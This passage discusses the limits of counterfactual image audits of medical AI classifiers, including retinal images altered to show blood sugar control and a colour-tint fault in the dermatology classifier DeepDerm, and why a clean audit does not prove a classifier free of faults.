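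The tester also has the advantage of seeing many pairs. If the generator occasionally adds a stray hair, it hardly matters across 960 pairs, but a doctor looking at one pair can't tell the hair from a feature that changed the score. Lang and colleagues likewise intend their method for studying models and data sets, and say it may not consistently explain an individual output.

The limits of counterfactuals are easier to forget when the images look realistic. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* presents altered retinal images that ophthalmologists could hardly tell from real ones. It suggests showing people with diabetes how their own eyes might look with good or poor blood sugar control. Such images could illustrate the disease well, but to predict what will happen to a particular patient's eye, researchers would need to follow patients over time.

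An audit that finds no faults doesn't prove that a classifier has none, because dermatologists can name only what they notice, and a classifier may depend on patterns that people can't see. One well-controlled example can prove only that a particular fault exists, such as a response to a pink tint. An audit also doesn't measure how often a fault leads to a wrong diagnosis. DeepDerm's score fell by at most 0.17 in the colour test, which would matter for a mole near the threshold but not for one far above it. A hospital that learned of this fault would still have to measure the classifier's accuracy on its own patients, with its own cameras and lamps.
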